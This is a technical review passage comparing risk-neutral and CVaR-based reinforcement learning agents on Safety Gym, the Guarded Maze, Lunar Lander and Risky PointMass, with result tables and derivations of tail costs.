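| WCSAC, trained at α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

The average-cost agent met its limit. Its mean cost was a third lower than the cost-blind agent's, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 was two and a half times as high. With a mean of 14.3, the highest possible CVaR at this α is 143, and the agent's CVaR was within 1% of that maximum. The worst 30 of its 300 test episodes contained about 99% of its total cost. The cost-blind agent's cost was spread across more episodes. Its worse half of episodes averaged 43, its better half less than 1, and its worst tenth 56.5.

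The returns suggest that SAC-Lagrangian's high-cost episodes are more likely to come from the robot sometimes getting stuck, as Yang and colleagues observed early in training, than from accepting a rare large loss for a higher average. An episode with 142 steps in the hazard loses at least 28 in step penalties alone, in a task where the best agent averages about 1. WCSAC at α = 0.9 also satisfied the average limit, with less cost and twice the return, so SAC-Lagrangian had not found the best policy even by its own standard. Once the average cost was below 15, the fine gave the agent little incentive to fix the episodes in which it got stuck. With only three seeds, a single badly trained policy could also account for all 30 high-cost episodes.

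### Ten seeds and harder tasks

The follow-up, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), uses ten seeds and adds a version of WCSAC that does not assume that future cost is Gaussian. This version's critic learns the quantiles of the future cost and averages those in the worst fraction α.

A toy game about spies shows when the choice between the Gaussian and quantile versions of WCSAC matters. A spy goes on up to 100 missions and chooses how much risk to take, and riskier missions bring more reward and more cost. In one variant, every spy completes all 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian. In the other, spies who gather too little information in their first five missions retire early, so total costs split into a low group and a high group. At α = 0.1, both versions of WCSAC kept the CVaR under the limit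 in the first variant, but only the quantile version did in the second.

On two standard Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, 100 test episodes per seed gave these results, with CVaR at α = 0.5:

| Agent | PointGoal return | PointGoal mean cost | PointGoal CVaR | CarButton return | CarButton mean cost | CarButton CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (cost-blind) | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
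| Limit on mean (SAC-Lagrangian) | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Limit on CVaR, Gaussian critic | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Limit on mean, quantile critic | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Limit on CVaR, quantile critic | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

On PointGoal, the Gaussian agent's mean cost was only 8% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, but its CVaR was 37% lower. Its return was also 16% lower, which is fairly good evidence that SAC-Lagrangian's uneven costs came with some extra return. The Gaussian agent was still not safe, because even the better half of its episodes had an average cost of 36.

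Yang and colleagues found that the weight on safety quickly settled at a small value for both SAC-Lagrangian and the Gaussian version in these two tasks, as if the critic had rated an unsafe policy as safe. Both agents were trained with the cost but underestimated it. The Gaussian shape can't be the only reason, since SAC-Lagrangian doesn't use the variance and also exceeded its limit.

The quantile version met every limit, but its returns were much lower. On PointGoal, moving the limit from the mean to the CVaR lowered the CVaR by 21% and the return by 40%. On CarButton, both quantile agents got almost no return, so we can learn little from their low costs about how to do that task safely.

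### How often episodes exceed the limit

CVaR combines how often costs are high with how high they are. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured the frequency by itself. They used three simplified Safety Gym tasks, a cost limit of 15 and ten seeds. PPO-Lagrangian held its average cost close to 15, as it should, and exceeded 15 in about 35% of episodes. Given the average, those episodes can have cost at most about 43 on average, so this was a frequent and moderate excess, unlike the rare and large one in StaticEnv. (There, hardly more than 10% of SAC-Lagrangian's episodes can have been over the limit, because the other 90% had almost no cost between them.)

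PPO-Lagrangian also had the highest return in all three tasks. It seems to have gained return from the high-cost episodes that a limit on average cost allows, although a higher average cost would produce the same pattern.

Jung and colleagues' own method limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds 15 to either 10% or 20%, and it stayed close to those targets. WCSAC should have met them too, because a CVaR within the limit at α = 0.1 implies that at most 10% of episodes exceed the limit. It did so in the simplest task but failed in the other two, and Jung and colleagues attribute the failures to the Gaussian approximation. Like value at risk, however, a limit on probability doesn't account for how far an episode exceeds the cost limit, so a cost of 16 counts the same as a cost of 1,000.

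### Averse to the tail, or just more careful

Studies usually set the same numerical limit on the average-cost agent's mean cost and the risk-averse agent's CVaR. This makes the comparison uneven, because CVaR is never below the mean, and an agent that keeps its CVaR under 15 often has a mean far below 15. In StaticEnv, WCSAC at α = 0.1 had a mean cost of 1.4. By the bound above, any agent with that mean has a CVaR of at most 14 at that α. An average-cost agent that met a limit of 1.5 would also have kept its CVaR within 15.

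Results from McCarthy and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained agents with ten seeds on a faster version of PointGoal1, with 400 steps per episode and a cost limit of 10.

| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| WCSAC, trained at α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| WCSAC, trained at α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
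| ORAC, trained at α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

ORAC, the paper's extension of WCSAC, favors actions during training that might turn out better than its critics' average estimate. The risk-averse agents cut tail cost by about two thirds and lost less than a tenth of the return. Mean cost fell by at least as large a proportion, so costs fell throughout the distribution but became no more even. SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR at α = 0.25 was 2.0 times its mean, and the ratio was 2.7 for WCSAC trained at that level. SAC-Lagrangian also exceeded its own limit of 10, so much of its tail reflects its failure to meet that constraint.

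A fairer test gives the average-cost agent a lower limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran this test on two velocity tasks with one seed. With a limit of 10 on the half-cheetah and 5 on the hopper, the CVaR of SAC-Lagrangian's cost at α = 0.1 fell to zero in both. However, its return on the half-cheetah was 1,693, against about 2,900 for their own risk-averse method. That method did equally well on the half-cheetah when they replaced the CVaR in its penalty with the mean, so its advantage there apparently came from the stricter penalty and the rest of the method, with no measurable benefit from focusing on the tail.

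*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports only mean costs in its main results, so they don't show how well the method limits CVaR. The method raises its penalty according to the CVaR of recent real episodes, which avoids WCSAC's reliance on a critic that may be wrong. On PointGoal1, Keswani and colleagues report a mean cost of 16.9, which is compatible with any CVaR from 17 to 169 at α = 0.1. On the half-cheetah the mean is zero, so no test episode had any cost and the CVaR is also zero.

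### The worst tenth of episodes in 2026

Tetteh and Fleming provide the broadest measurement of these tails. They ran five average-cost algorithms on three navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 100 test episodes per trained policy. In the nine combinations they report, the CVaR at α = 0.1 was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also exceeded the limit on average, so they are poor examples of the tail costs that an average-cost limit allows. SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, for instance, had a mean cost of 48 and a CVaR of 116.

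The one exception among the nine was CPO on PointGoal1, with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. In a further comparison, SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1 had a mean of 8 and a CVaR of 76, close to the maximum of 80. Both agents had good averages despite bad episodes. But CPO's return was 2.9, while other algorithms reached 25, and SAC-Lagrangian's was zero. Neither agent gained return from its bad episodes, which again suggests poor control rather than risks that raised return.

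Stricter constraints did not help in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds in 38 single-seed runs, including a quantile critic like WCSAC's and a method that shows the agent how much of its cost allowance is left. On PointGoal1, return fell toward zero as the penalty grew, while the CVaR at α = 0.1 stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the task takes the robot. But McCarthy and colleagues trained much safer agents on their version of the same task, which makes it doubtful that the task itself is the limit. Their agents had shorter episodes and trained for 5 million steps, against 1 million in Tetteh and Fleming's main comparisons.

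The study also plots CVaR and return together over the course of training for many of the 38 runs, which is the kind of record needed to test for drift. But these agents were trained to reduce their cost, so the plots can't show how the tail changes when agents are trained only on reward.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

Episodes with the same total cost can differ in how their violations are distributed over time. A cost of 100 can mean 50 contacts of two steps each or one unbroken stay of 100 steps. A natural measure of this difference is the largest number of unsafe steps in a row. It would matter where harm builds up with exposure, as with heat or radiation, and much less where each contact does separate damage.

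The comparisons above summarize episodes by total cost, but some also give indirect evidence about runs of violations. Tetteh and Fleming plot the accumulated cost step by step for 40 episodes of one risk-averse policy per task. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, it climbs over substantial parts of the episode, so the tail there comes from long exposure rather than a single bad moment. StaticEnv has only one hazard, so SAC-Lagrangian's episodes with around 142 violations must have involved staying in it for a long time or returning to it repeatedly.

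Discounting also makes WCSAC's training sensitive to runs of consecutive violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unbroken run of 142 violations has a discounted cost of about 76 at its first step, while the same number spread evenly over 1,000 steps comes to about 14. Yang and colleagues discount the limit as well, assuming that cost builds up evenly, so a limit of 15 per episode becomes 1.5. An agent about to enter a long run of violations is therefore much further over the limit than one that will commit the same number at scattered moments in the episode.

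## The Guarded Maze: a shortcut that pays on average

In Safety Gym, violations rarely reduce the agent's reward, so they are weak evidence of how it treats a risk of large losses. The Guarded Maze, which Greenberg and colleagues built to test a new risk-averse training method, subtracts harm directly from the reward instead of recording it as a separate cost signal. A shortcut to the target occasionally leads to a large loss but still gives a higher return on average. Agents trained to maximize expected return learn to take the shortcut after experiencing the loss thousands of times in training.

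### The price of the shortcut

The maze is an 8-by-8 area with walls. The agent starts at a random point in the lower left quarter and earns 16 points for reaching a fixed target. It loses one point per step, up to a total of 32, and the episode ends at the target or after 160 steps. The short route leads through a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes a guard is present, and the agent receives a penalty for passing, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent observes only its own location, so it can't check for the guard before it picks a route.

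The expected penalty from the guard is $0.2 \times 32 = 6.4$ points. The long route avoids this penalty, but it is still worse on average if it adds more than about six steps.

The tail looks very different. The chance that a trip through the zone costs more than $x$ is $0.2\,e^{-x/32}$, which equals 5% at

$$x = 32 \ln 4 \approx 44.4 .$$

Exponentially distributed payments that exceed any given threshold do so by 32 points on average. The worst 5% of payments start at 44.4 points, so they average about 76. The long route would have to add 76 steps to be as bad, and the cap on step penalties makes this impossible.

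Greenberg and colleagues trained each of their agents on 250 batches of 400 episodes. The paper's appendix gives these test scores:

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR of returns, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (risk-neutral) | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN (risk-neutral) | 3 | −73 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN trained on CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR (the paper's method) | 2 | −7 |

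Ordinary policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they lead to high returns, learned the shortcut. Its scores fit a route of about six steps, since 16 − 6 − 6.4 gives a mean of 3.6 and 16 − 6 − 76.4 gives a CVaR of about −66. CeSoR learned the long route, and its mean of 2 implies about 14 steps. The shortcut saves about eight steps but adds an expected penalty of 6.4 points. On average, the risk-neutral agent scores about 2 points more per episode than CeSoR, but its CVaR is 56 points worse.

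Very little risk aversion is enough to reverse this choice. For any α of at least 0.2, the mean of the worst fraction α of payments is $6.4/\alpha$, which is more than eight steps whenever α is below 0.8. An agent that ignores only the best quarter of its outcomes (α = 0.75) should therefore take the long route.

### An informed choice

Lack of data probably doesn't explain the shortcut. At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target through the guarded zone, so a batch of 400 contained around 56 guard penalties. The penalties vary so much that a 2-point advantage is hard to detect in one batch, but it should be clear over dozens of batches.

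Further evidence comes from QR-DQN, a distributional method that estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the mean. The standard version still picks the action with the highest mean, and it had a CVaR of −73 despite estimating the bad outcomes.

The shortcut is also easier to find than the long route, so policy gradient might have settled on it even if it had been slightly worse on average. Raising the guard's mean payment from 32 to 60 would test this. The expected payment would then be 12, and a risk-neutral agent that responds to the expected payment should switch to the long route.

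Greenberg and colleagues include the risk-neutral agent to show the trade-off between mean and CVaR. They do not treat its shortcut as a fault, and they stress that "each method legitimately optimizes its own objective." They also chose each agent's final policy by its own objective, using the best validation mean for policy gradient and the best validation CVaR for the risk-averse methods. For the risk-neutral agent, both training and selection therefore favored the shortcut, which has the higher average return.

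The maze is a poor example of drift, however, because the untrained agent already went through the guarded zone in 70% of episodes. At that rate, the worst 5% of payments average about 65. If those early episodes also lost 20 to 32 points on steps, the initial CVaR was between about −69 and −81, compared with −63 after training. The agent's tail risk probably fell a little as it learned to reach the target quickly.

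### Why training on the worst 5% failed

The standard CVaR agent scored −32 in both columns because it never reached the target. It stayed away from the guard and wandered until it had lost all 32 points. Its CVaR is better than the risk-neutral agent's, but far below the long route's −7.

The cause lies in how the method estimates its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy. In a batch of $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$, let $\hat q$ be the return at the 5% quantile. The estimate is

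$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) ,$$

where the last factor is the direction that makes the actions in episode $i$ more likely. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, only the worst 20 count. The factor $R_i - \hat q$ is never positive, so each update can push the policy away from what it did in bad episodes but can't directly reinforce what it did in good ones.

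At first this worked. The agent learned to avoid the guarded zone, and the share of episodes that reached the target by the long route rose from about 10% to as much as 50% around the fifteenth batch. But none of these successes was among the worst 20, so none influenced the policy. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

After about ten batches, the worst 20 episodes in most batches had met neither the guard nor the target and had a return of exactly −32. The quantile $\hat q$ was then also −32, so every term in the sum was zero and the gradient vanished. Most of the remaining change came from the optimizer's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward. By the thirtieth batch, 90% of episodes had a return of −32.

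Greenberg and colleagues prove that escape from this state is very unlikely. If a fraction $\beta > \alpha$ of a policy's episodes share the lowest return, the chance that any of the next $n$ batches gets training moving again is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2} .$$

For β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and $N$ = 400, the bound is less than one in ten million even over a million batches. Larger batches only lower it. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy doesn't help either, because that policy already takes the shortcut.

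### CeSoR: mild risk aversion first, costly guards more often

CeSoR, short for Cross-entropy Soft-Risk, makes two changes to this method. The first is to start with α = 1, which is ordinary risk-neutral training, and lower it steadily. At update $m$ of $M$, the risk level is

$$\alpha' = \max\Big(\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big) .$$

With 250 updates, α′ is about 0.5 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200. Successful episodes therefore contribute to the updates early in training, when the agent still has to learn how to reach the target.

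The second change makes bad conditions more common in training. CeSoR adjusts the guard's probability and mean payment toward the values found in the worst episodes. It draws 80% of each batch from this harsher maze and 20% from the original. Once the agent avoids the guarded zone, the guard no longer affects its return, and the settings drift back to their original values.

The agent needed both changes to learn the long route. With the gradual risk level alone, it learned the shortcut while α′ was high. By the time α′ was low enough to discourage the shortcut, the agent had stopped trying the long route and could no longer learn it. With the harsher guards alone, the agent showed the same blindness to success as under standard CVaR training.

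It is less clear why the harsher guards make the agent cautious early on. CeSoR gives each episode from the altered maze an importance weight, the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. With exact weights, the oversampling would make the estimate less noisy without changing its average. But Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. Suppose the altered maze has a guard in 80% of episodes and a mean payment of 64. Payments above about 59 then count for more than they should, which may explain some of the early caution.

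CeSoR also depends on control over the environment. A designer can make a simulated guard greedier, and Greenberg and colleagues used the same approach for a driving task and a server-allocation task. But many real risks can't be controlled this way. The three later methods below don't need this control.

### A mixture of two policies

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the idea that a cautious agent needs to behave differently from a risk-neutral one in only a few places. Their policy, MIX, is

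$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,\pi^{n}(a \mid s) ,$$

where $\pi^n$ is a risk-neutral policy, $\pi'$ is an adjustable one, and the weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 1 sets how often the agent follows $\pi'$ in state $s$.

They tested it at α = 0.1 on a smaller 6-by-6 maze with a reward of 10 at the goal. Standard CVaR training failed here too, with a gradient of zero most of the time. MIX, which was given a ready-made risk-neutral policy for this task, learned the long route. After training, $w$ was high only near the starting cell. Once the agent has set off in the safe direction, the quickest way to the goal is also safe, so the two kinds of agent differ in only one early decision.

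In this maze, a red cell replaces the occasional guard and adds random noise to the reward on every visit, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The worst tenth of these draws average about −53, so the cell is bad for CVaR. The shortcut is still better on average because it is shorter. This version tests whether an agent avoids variable returns, but it no longer tests a rare loss, since about half of all visits bring one.

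### Return Capping

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode in the batch but count any return above a cap $C$ as $C$, so the agent maximizes $\mathbb{E}[\min(R, C)]$. They prove that this gives a CVaR-optimal policy if $C$ is the α-quantile of that policy's returns.

For the original guard, they put that quantile at −3.7. The shortcut returns about 10 when no guard is present and the long route returns about 2, but the cap lowers both to −3.7. This removes the shortcut's advantage, while guard payments above about 14 still pull its return below the cap. The shortcut's capped average is about 4 points below the cap, so the long route does better.

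The right cap is unknown in advance, so the method estimates it from recent batches and keeps it above a chosen minimum. Mead and colleagues also made the maze harder by removing the limit of 32 on step penalties. Wandering for a whole episode then costs about 160 points, which is worse than the shortcut even in the tail, and a risk-averse agent may settle for the shortcut as the lesser evil. Six seeds per method, at α = 0.05, ended as follows. (CVaR-PPO applies PPO to the worst 5% of episodes.)

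| Method | Long route | Shortcut | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The CVaR-PPO run that ended on the shortcut failed by its own objective, but a policy gradient agent on the same route did not.

The Return Capping study also uses a grid version with a noisy cell like the one in the MIX study. It notes that the routes in the earlier grid took 9 and 11 steps, which made the long route fairly easy to find, so it moves the goal to make them 6 and 14 steps. At α = 0.2, CVaR-PPO reliably learned the long route in the new grid, but Return Capping needed only about half as many steps of experience.

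In both mazes, Return Capping gave its worst results when the minimum cap was set to the theoretically correct value, and training drifted to the shortcut. Mead and colleagues think a lower cap makes the agent indifferent to the length of its route at first, as long as it reaches the goal, which gives it time to discover the longer route.

### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage train on a weighted sum of CVaR and the average of the quantiles below α, which are the same quantity:

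$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[q_\beta(R)\big] .$$

The objective is unchanged, but the second term allows a different way of learning. A neural network predicts the quantiles of future return from each state. The agent can then learn from every action by comparing its outcome with the relevant quantile, so successful episodes also contribute to learning. Luo and Delage haven't proved that this part of the method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

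One experiment used a maze with a noisy cell and α = 0.1, and measured the share of episodes on the long route over ten seeds. The proposed method switched to the long route quickly and stayed there. Standard CVaR training learned no reasonable policy. Return Capping reached high returns but did not settle on the long route in every seed.

This comparison is probably unfair to Return Capping. Luo and Delage set its cap to the quantile of the optimal policy. Theory recommends this choice, but Mead and colleagues found that it worked worst in mazes. Still, four research papers report the same main result, that standard CVaR training failed in every maze and a modified method found the long route.

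### Lunar Lander and Inverted Pendulum

The same groups tested their methods on two standard control tasks with added noise. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it without crashing. Luo and colleagues divided the ground in half and added zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the reward for landing on the right. A risk-averse agent should land on the left.

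Both sides are equally good on average, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either. Mead and colleagues point out that a policy that always lands on the left can be optimal for both the mean and CVaR. A risk-neutral agent that lands on the right in this version is therefore not accepting a risk in exchange for a higher average.

A 70-point bonus for landing on the right restored the trade-off between average and tail returns. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the noise averages −140, so the right side is 70 points better on average and about 70 points worse in the tail. Return Capping and CVaR-PPO both learned to land on the left, but CVaR-PPO flew too cautiously and stopped improving. MIX ended up with the risk-neutral policy. However, Return Capping set its minimum cap using the score of a risk-neutral agent, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

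Results for the zero-mean version differ between studies. Luo and colleagues, with α = 0.1 and 30 episodes per update, found that MIX matched the risk-neutral agent's return by the end of training while choosing the left side more often. Luo and Delage, with α = 0.2 and 20 episodes per update, found MIX only marginally better than standard CVaR training. Only their own method chose the left side almost every time. Return Capping earned nearly the same return as their method but chose the left side less often.

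In Inverted Pendulum, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step for up to 300 steps. Luo and Delage added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the reward for every step on which the cart was more than 0.01 to the right of the center. The noise again has a mean of zero, but the spread of the total grows with each noisy step. A cart that spent the whole episode there would still average 300 points, but the worst fifth of its episodes would average about 58.

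Standard CVaR training did work on this task. It learned slowly but kept the cart out of the noisy region, and Luo and colleagues had found the same with the boundary at 0.04. The agent earns a point on every step, so returns vary even among poor policies and the gradient doesn't vanish as it does in the maze. Return Capping and Luo and Delage's method both scored well on average, but of the two, only Luo and Delage's consistently avoided the noise.

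Mead and colleagues also include a betting game in which taking risks raises the expected return far more than in any of these tasks. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. The risk-neutral optimum is to bet everything each time, which leaves 1,024 tokens with probability $0.8^6$, about 26%, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 268. Standard CVaR training at α = 0.2 produced a policy that bets almost nothing, while Return Capping found one with a better CVaR. An evaluator would see a total loss within a handful of episodes of this game, whereas in the Guarded Maze fewer than one shortcut in a hundred brings a penalty above 100 points.

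## Risky PointMass and Risky Ant: crossing a zone with a rare large penalty

In the Guarded Maze, the risk-neutral agent took a dangerous shortcut because it gave a higher average return. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduces two similar navigation tasks, Risky PointMass and Risky Ant, in which a zone on the direct route to the goal occasionally inflicts a large penalty. In Risky PointMass, the simpler task, risk-neutral agents cross the zone even though doing so lowers their average return. Most of the agents learned from a fixed record of another agent's experience, so a shortage of data is a plausible cause.

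### A square with a dangerous middle

In Risky PointMass, the agent is a point that moves around a 1-by-1 square. The goal is near one corner, at (0.1, 0.1), and the risky zone is a disc of radius 0.3 around the center. Each episode starts at a random place outside the disc. At every step the agent can move up to 0.1 along each axis, and it loses 0.1 points plus its distance from the goal, so it does best to arrive quickly. On each step inside the zone, it also has a 10% chance of losing 50 points. The episode ends when the agent comes within 0.1 of the goal or after 100 steps. The penalty is part of the reward, so none of these agents is cost-blind.

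Ma and colleagues first trained a risk-neutral agent, a distributional version of SAC, in this environment for 100 episodes. They saved all of its experience, including the early episodes when it still performed poorly, and trained the other agents only on that record, a method called offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent can't try actions itself, so it has to judge the zone from what the first agent happened to experience there.

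Offline agents tend to overrate actions that are rare in the data, because they never get to test them. CODAC, the paper's method, corrects for this. Its critic predicts the quantiles of the future return for each action, and the theoretical version of the method lowers all of them by an amount proportional to $p/q - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the action under the policy and $q$ is its share of the data in that state. If the policy would choose an action half the time and the action makes up a tenth of the data, this factor is 4. The risk-neutral version maximizes the average of all the quantiles, while the risk-averse version maximizes the average of the lowest tenth, which is the CVaR of returns at α = 0.1. Both versions use the same data, critic and correction, so comparing them shows the effect of the objective alone.

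### Better in a typical episode, worse on average

Each agent ran 100 test episodes from the same starting points, and the figures below are averages over five seeds. Violations are the total steps inside the zone across all 100 episodes. Besides the two main versions of CODAC, the table includes one trained on the Wang measure, which counts all outcomes but gives bad ones more weight. CQL is an offline method that estimates only the mean. ORAAC, from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), maximizes CVaR but also imitates the recorded behavior.

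| Agent | Mean return | Median return | CVaR of returns, α = 0.1 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-collecting agent (risk-neutral) | −7.69 | −3.82 | −49.9 | 94 |
| CODAC, risk-neutral | −8.60 | −4.05 | −51.96 | 108.3 |
| CODAC, risk-averse | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.73 | 0 |
| CODAC, Wang measure | −6.01 | −4.46 | −16.80 | 7 |
| CQL (risk-neutral) | −7.51 | −4.18 | −43.44 | 93.4 |
| ORAAC (risk-averse) | −10.67 | −4.55 | −64.12 | 138.7 |

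Risk-neutral CODAC scored 0.84 points higher than the risk-averse version in the median episode, but its mean was 2.55 points lower, even though it was trained to maximize the mean. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.62 for the risk-neutral version and 0.42 for the risk-averse one, so the difference in means is more than three standard errors. Chance variation in the number of penalties could explain most of the risk-neutral version's larger spread.

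The violations account for the risk-neutral agent's lower return. Each step inside the zone carries an expected penalty of $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ points, and the agent averaged 1.083 violations per episode (108.3 in 100 episodes), for an expected loss of about 5.4 points. Without the penalties, it would have averaged about −3.2. The risk-averse agent never entered the zone and averaged −6.05. Crossing the zone therefore saved about 2.9 points of travel per episode, less than the 5.4 points lost to penalties.

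CVaR, the average return over the worst ten of 100 episodes, was −52 for the risk-neutral agent and −15 for the risk-averse agent. Over the other ninety episodes, the averages work out to −3.8 and −5.1. A developer who compared medians would wrongly pick the risk-neutral agent, and so might one who ran only a few tests. Ten episodes of risk-neutral CODAC contain about 11 steps in the zone, and there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them brings a penalty.

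### The price of going around

The geometry confirms that the detour is better on average, although the table doesn't show whether the risk-averse agent was simply a better navigator. From a start at (0.9, 0.9), the corner farthest from the goal, the straight route takes eight steps and loses 5 or 6 points before penalties. Four or five of those steps fall inside the disc, for an expected penalty of 20 to 25 points. A route that skirts the disc takes about 13 steps and loses about 4 points more than the straight route does before penalties. That is less than the expected penalty for a single step inside the disc, so even a risk-neutral agent starting from this corner should stay out entirely.

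If starting points are spread evenly, the disc lies between the start and the goal in only about 44% of episodes. Staying out of it should therefore lower the return by less than 2 points per episode on average. Risk-averse CODAC lost more than that because, as Ma and colleagues observed, it moved well away from the zone before heading for the goal.

A later method, *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026), came closer to the ideal. It used a diffusion model to generate whole paths and steered it toward paths with a high CVaR at α = 0.1. Its agent had a mean of −4.7 and a median of −3.6, with no violations. On those figures, an agent can stay out of the zone without doing worse, even in the typical episode, although the median varied by about 1 point between seeds.

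*Diffusion Policies for Risk-Averse Behavior Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the main comparison with another method, UDAC. The risk-neutral version had a mean of −9.4 and 99 violations, while the version trained on CVaR had a mean of −5.8 and no violations. This confirmation is useful because many of the other rows in these later papers reuse Ma and colleagues' original numbers. *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a weaker result in the same direction on a task with three drones, 15 sensors and a risk region. The version trained on CVaR at α = 0.15 had the fewest violations and a slightly higher average return than its risk-neutral counterpart.

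### Why risk-neutral agents crossed

Crossing the PointMass zone was a mistake by the risk-neutral agents' own standard, but it is less clear what caused it.

Ma and colleagues suggest that one reason for CQL's poor mean is that the mean is very sensitive to outliers, which may be missing from the training data. But this dataset is very unlikely to contain no penalties. If the data-collecting agent entered the zone about as often during training as in its tests, the dataset should contain around 94 steps there and about nine penalties, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 20,000.

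The record could still understate how often penalties occur. Crossing saved the risk-neutral agent about 2.7 points per step in the zone, so it would be worthwhile if the penalty struck on fewer than about 5.3% of those steps. In 94 steps with a true rate of 10%, the chance of seeing four penalties or fewer is about 4%. That is possible for one dataset, but not a likely explanation. (Coverage of any particular spot in the zone is much thinner, and a neural network has to generalize from a handful of scattered losses.)

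Risk-averse CODAC learned from the same record and stayed out of the zone, so the record contained enough information to identify the zone as dangerous. But the risk-averse agent had an easier problem, because it mainly needed to detect that large losses happen there, while a risk-neutral agent needs a fairly accurate estimate of how often they happen. Suppose the penalty had appeared on only 3% of the recorded steps in the zone. The estimated penalty would then average 1.5 points per step, and a risk-neutral agent should cross. Over the worst tenth of outcomes, it would average $0.03 \times 50 / 0.1 = 15$ points per step, and a risk-averse agent should still go around.

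The way CODAC's critic learns may also have played a part. For the quantile at level $\tau$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_\kappa(\delta;\tau) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}\big| \times \begin{cases} \delta^2/(2\kappa) & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa , \\ |\delta| - \kappa/2 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the observed target and the prediction, and $\kappa$ is 1 in these experiments. Once the gap exceeds 1 point, the slope no longer depends on its size. A prediction that is 50 points too high therefore gets the same correction as one that is 2 points too high. With ordinary squared error, the correction would be 25 times as large.

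With enough training this hardly matters, since the quantiles end up within about a point of their correct values. But the PointMass agents trained for only 10,000 updates, compared with a million in Risky Ant. If the lowest tenth of the quantiles had moved only halfway, the critic would have predicted a loss of 25 there instead of 50. The average penalty for a step in the zone would then seem to be 2.5 points, slightly less than the step saves, and the risk-neutral agent would cross. The risk-averse agent would stay out because the predicted loss in its worst tenth would still be 25. The critic's predicted quantiles inside the zone would show whether this happened.

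This can't be the full explanation, because CQL estimates the mean directly with squared errors and it also crossed the zone. The data-collecting agent crossed too, although it learned by acting in the environment, so offline learning isn't the only problem. Its mean of −7.69 was also below what a detour achieves. That agent had trained for only 100 episodes, whereas the Guarded Maze agents had trained for 100,000. Training it for much longer would be the simplest test of whether it eventually learns to go around.

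The violation counts suggest that the risk-neutral agents had learned the zone was bad but underestimated how bad. The geometry implies that an agent that headed straight for the goal from every starting point would spend roughly 165 steps in the zone per 100 episodes. CQL and risk-neutral CODAC spent 93 and 108 steps there, respectively. The comparison is rough because a small change of route can add or remove a step in the zone.

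A risk-averse objective isn't sufficient either. ORAAC was trained on CVaR, but it had the most violations in the table and the lowest mean. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its imitation of the recorded behavior, which came from a risk-neutral agent and included many poor early episodes. None of the recorded episodes came from a policy that avoided the zone completely, so risk-averse CODAC had to depart from the recorded behavior to do so.

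### Risky Ant

Risky Ant replaces the point with a simulated four-legged robot and enlarges the map. The goal is at (10, 10), and the zone is a disc of radius 3 around (5, 5). At each step, the robot receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal and a small bonus for speed. Each episode lasts up to 200 steps. The data-collecting agent trained for 5,000 episodes.

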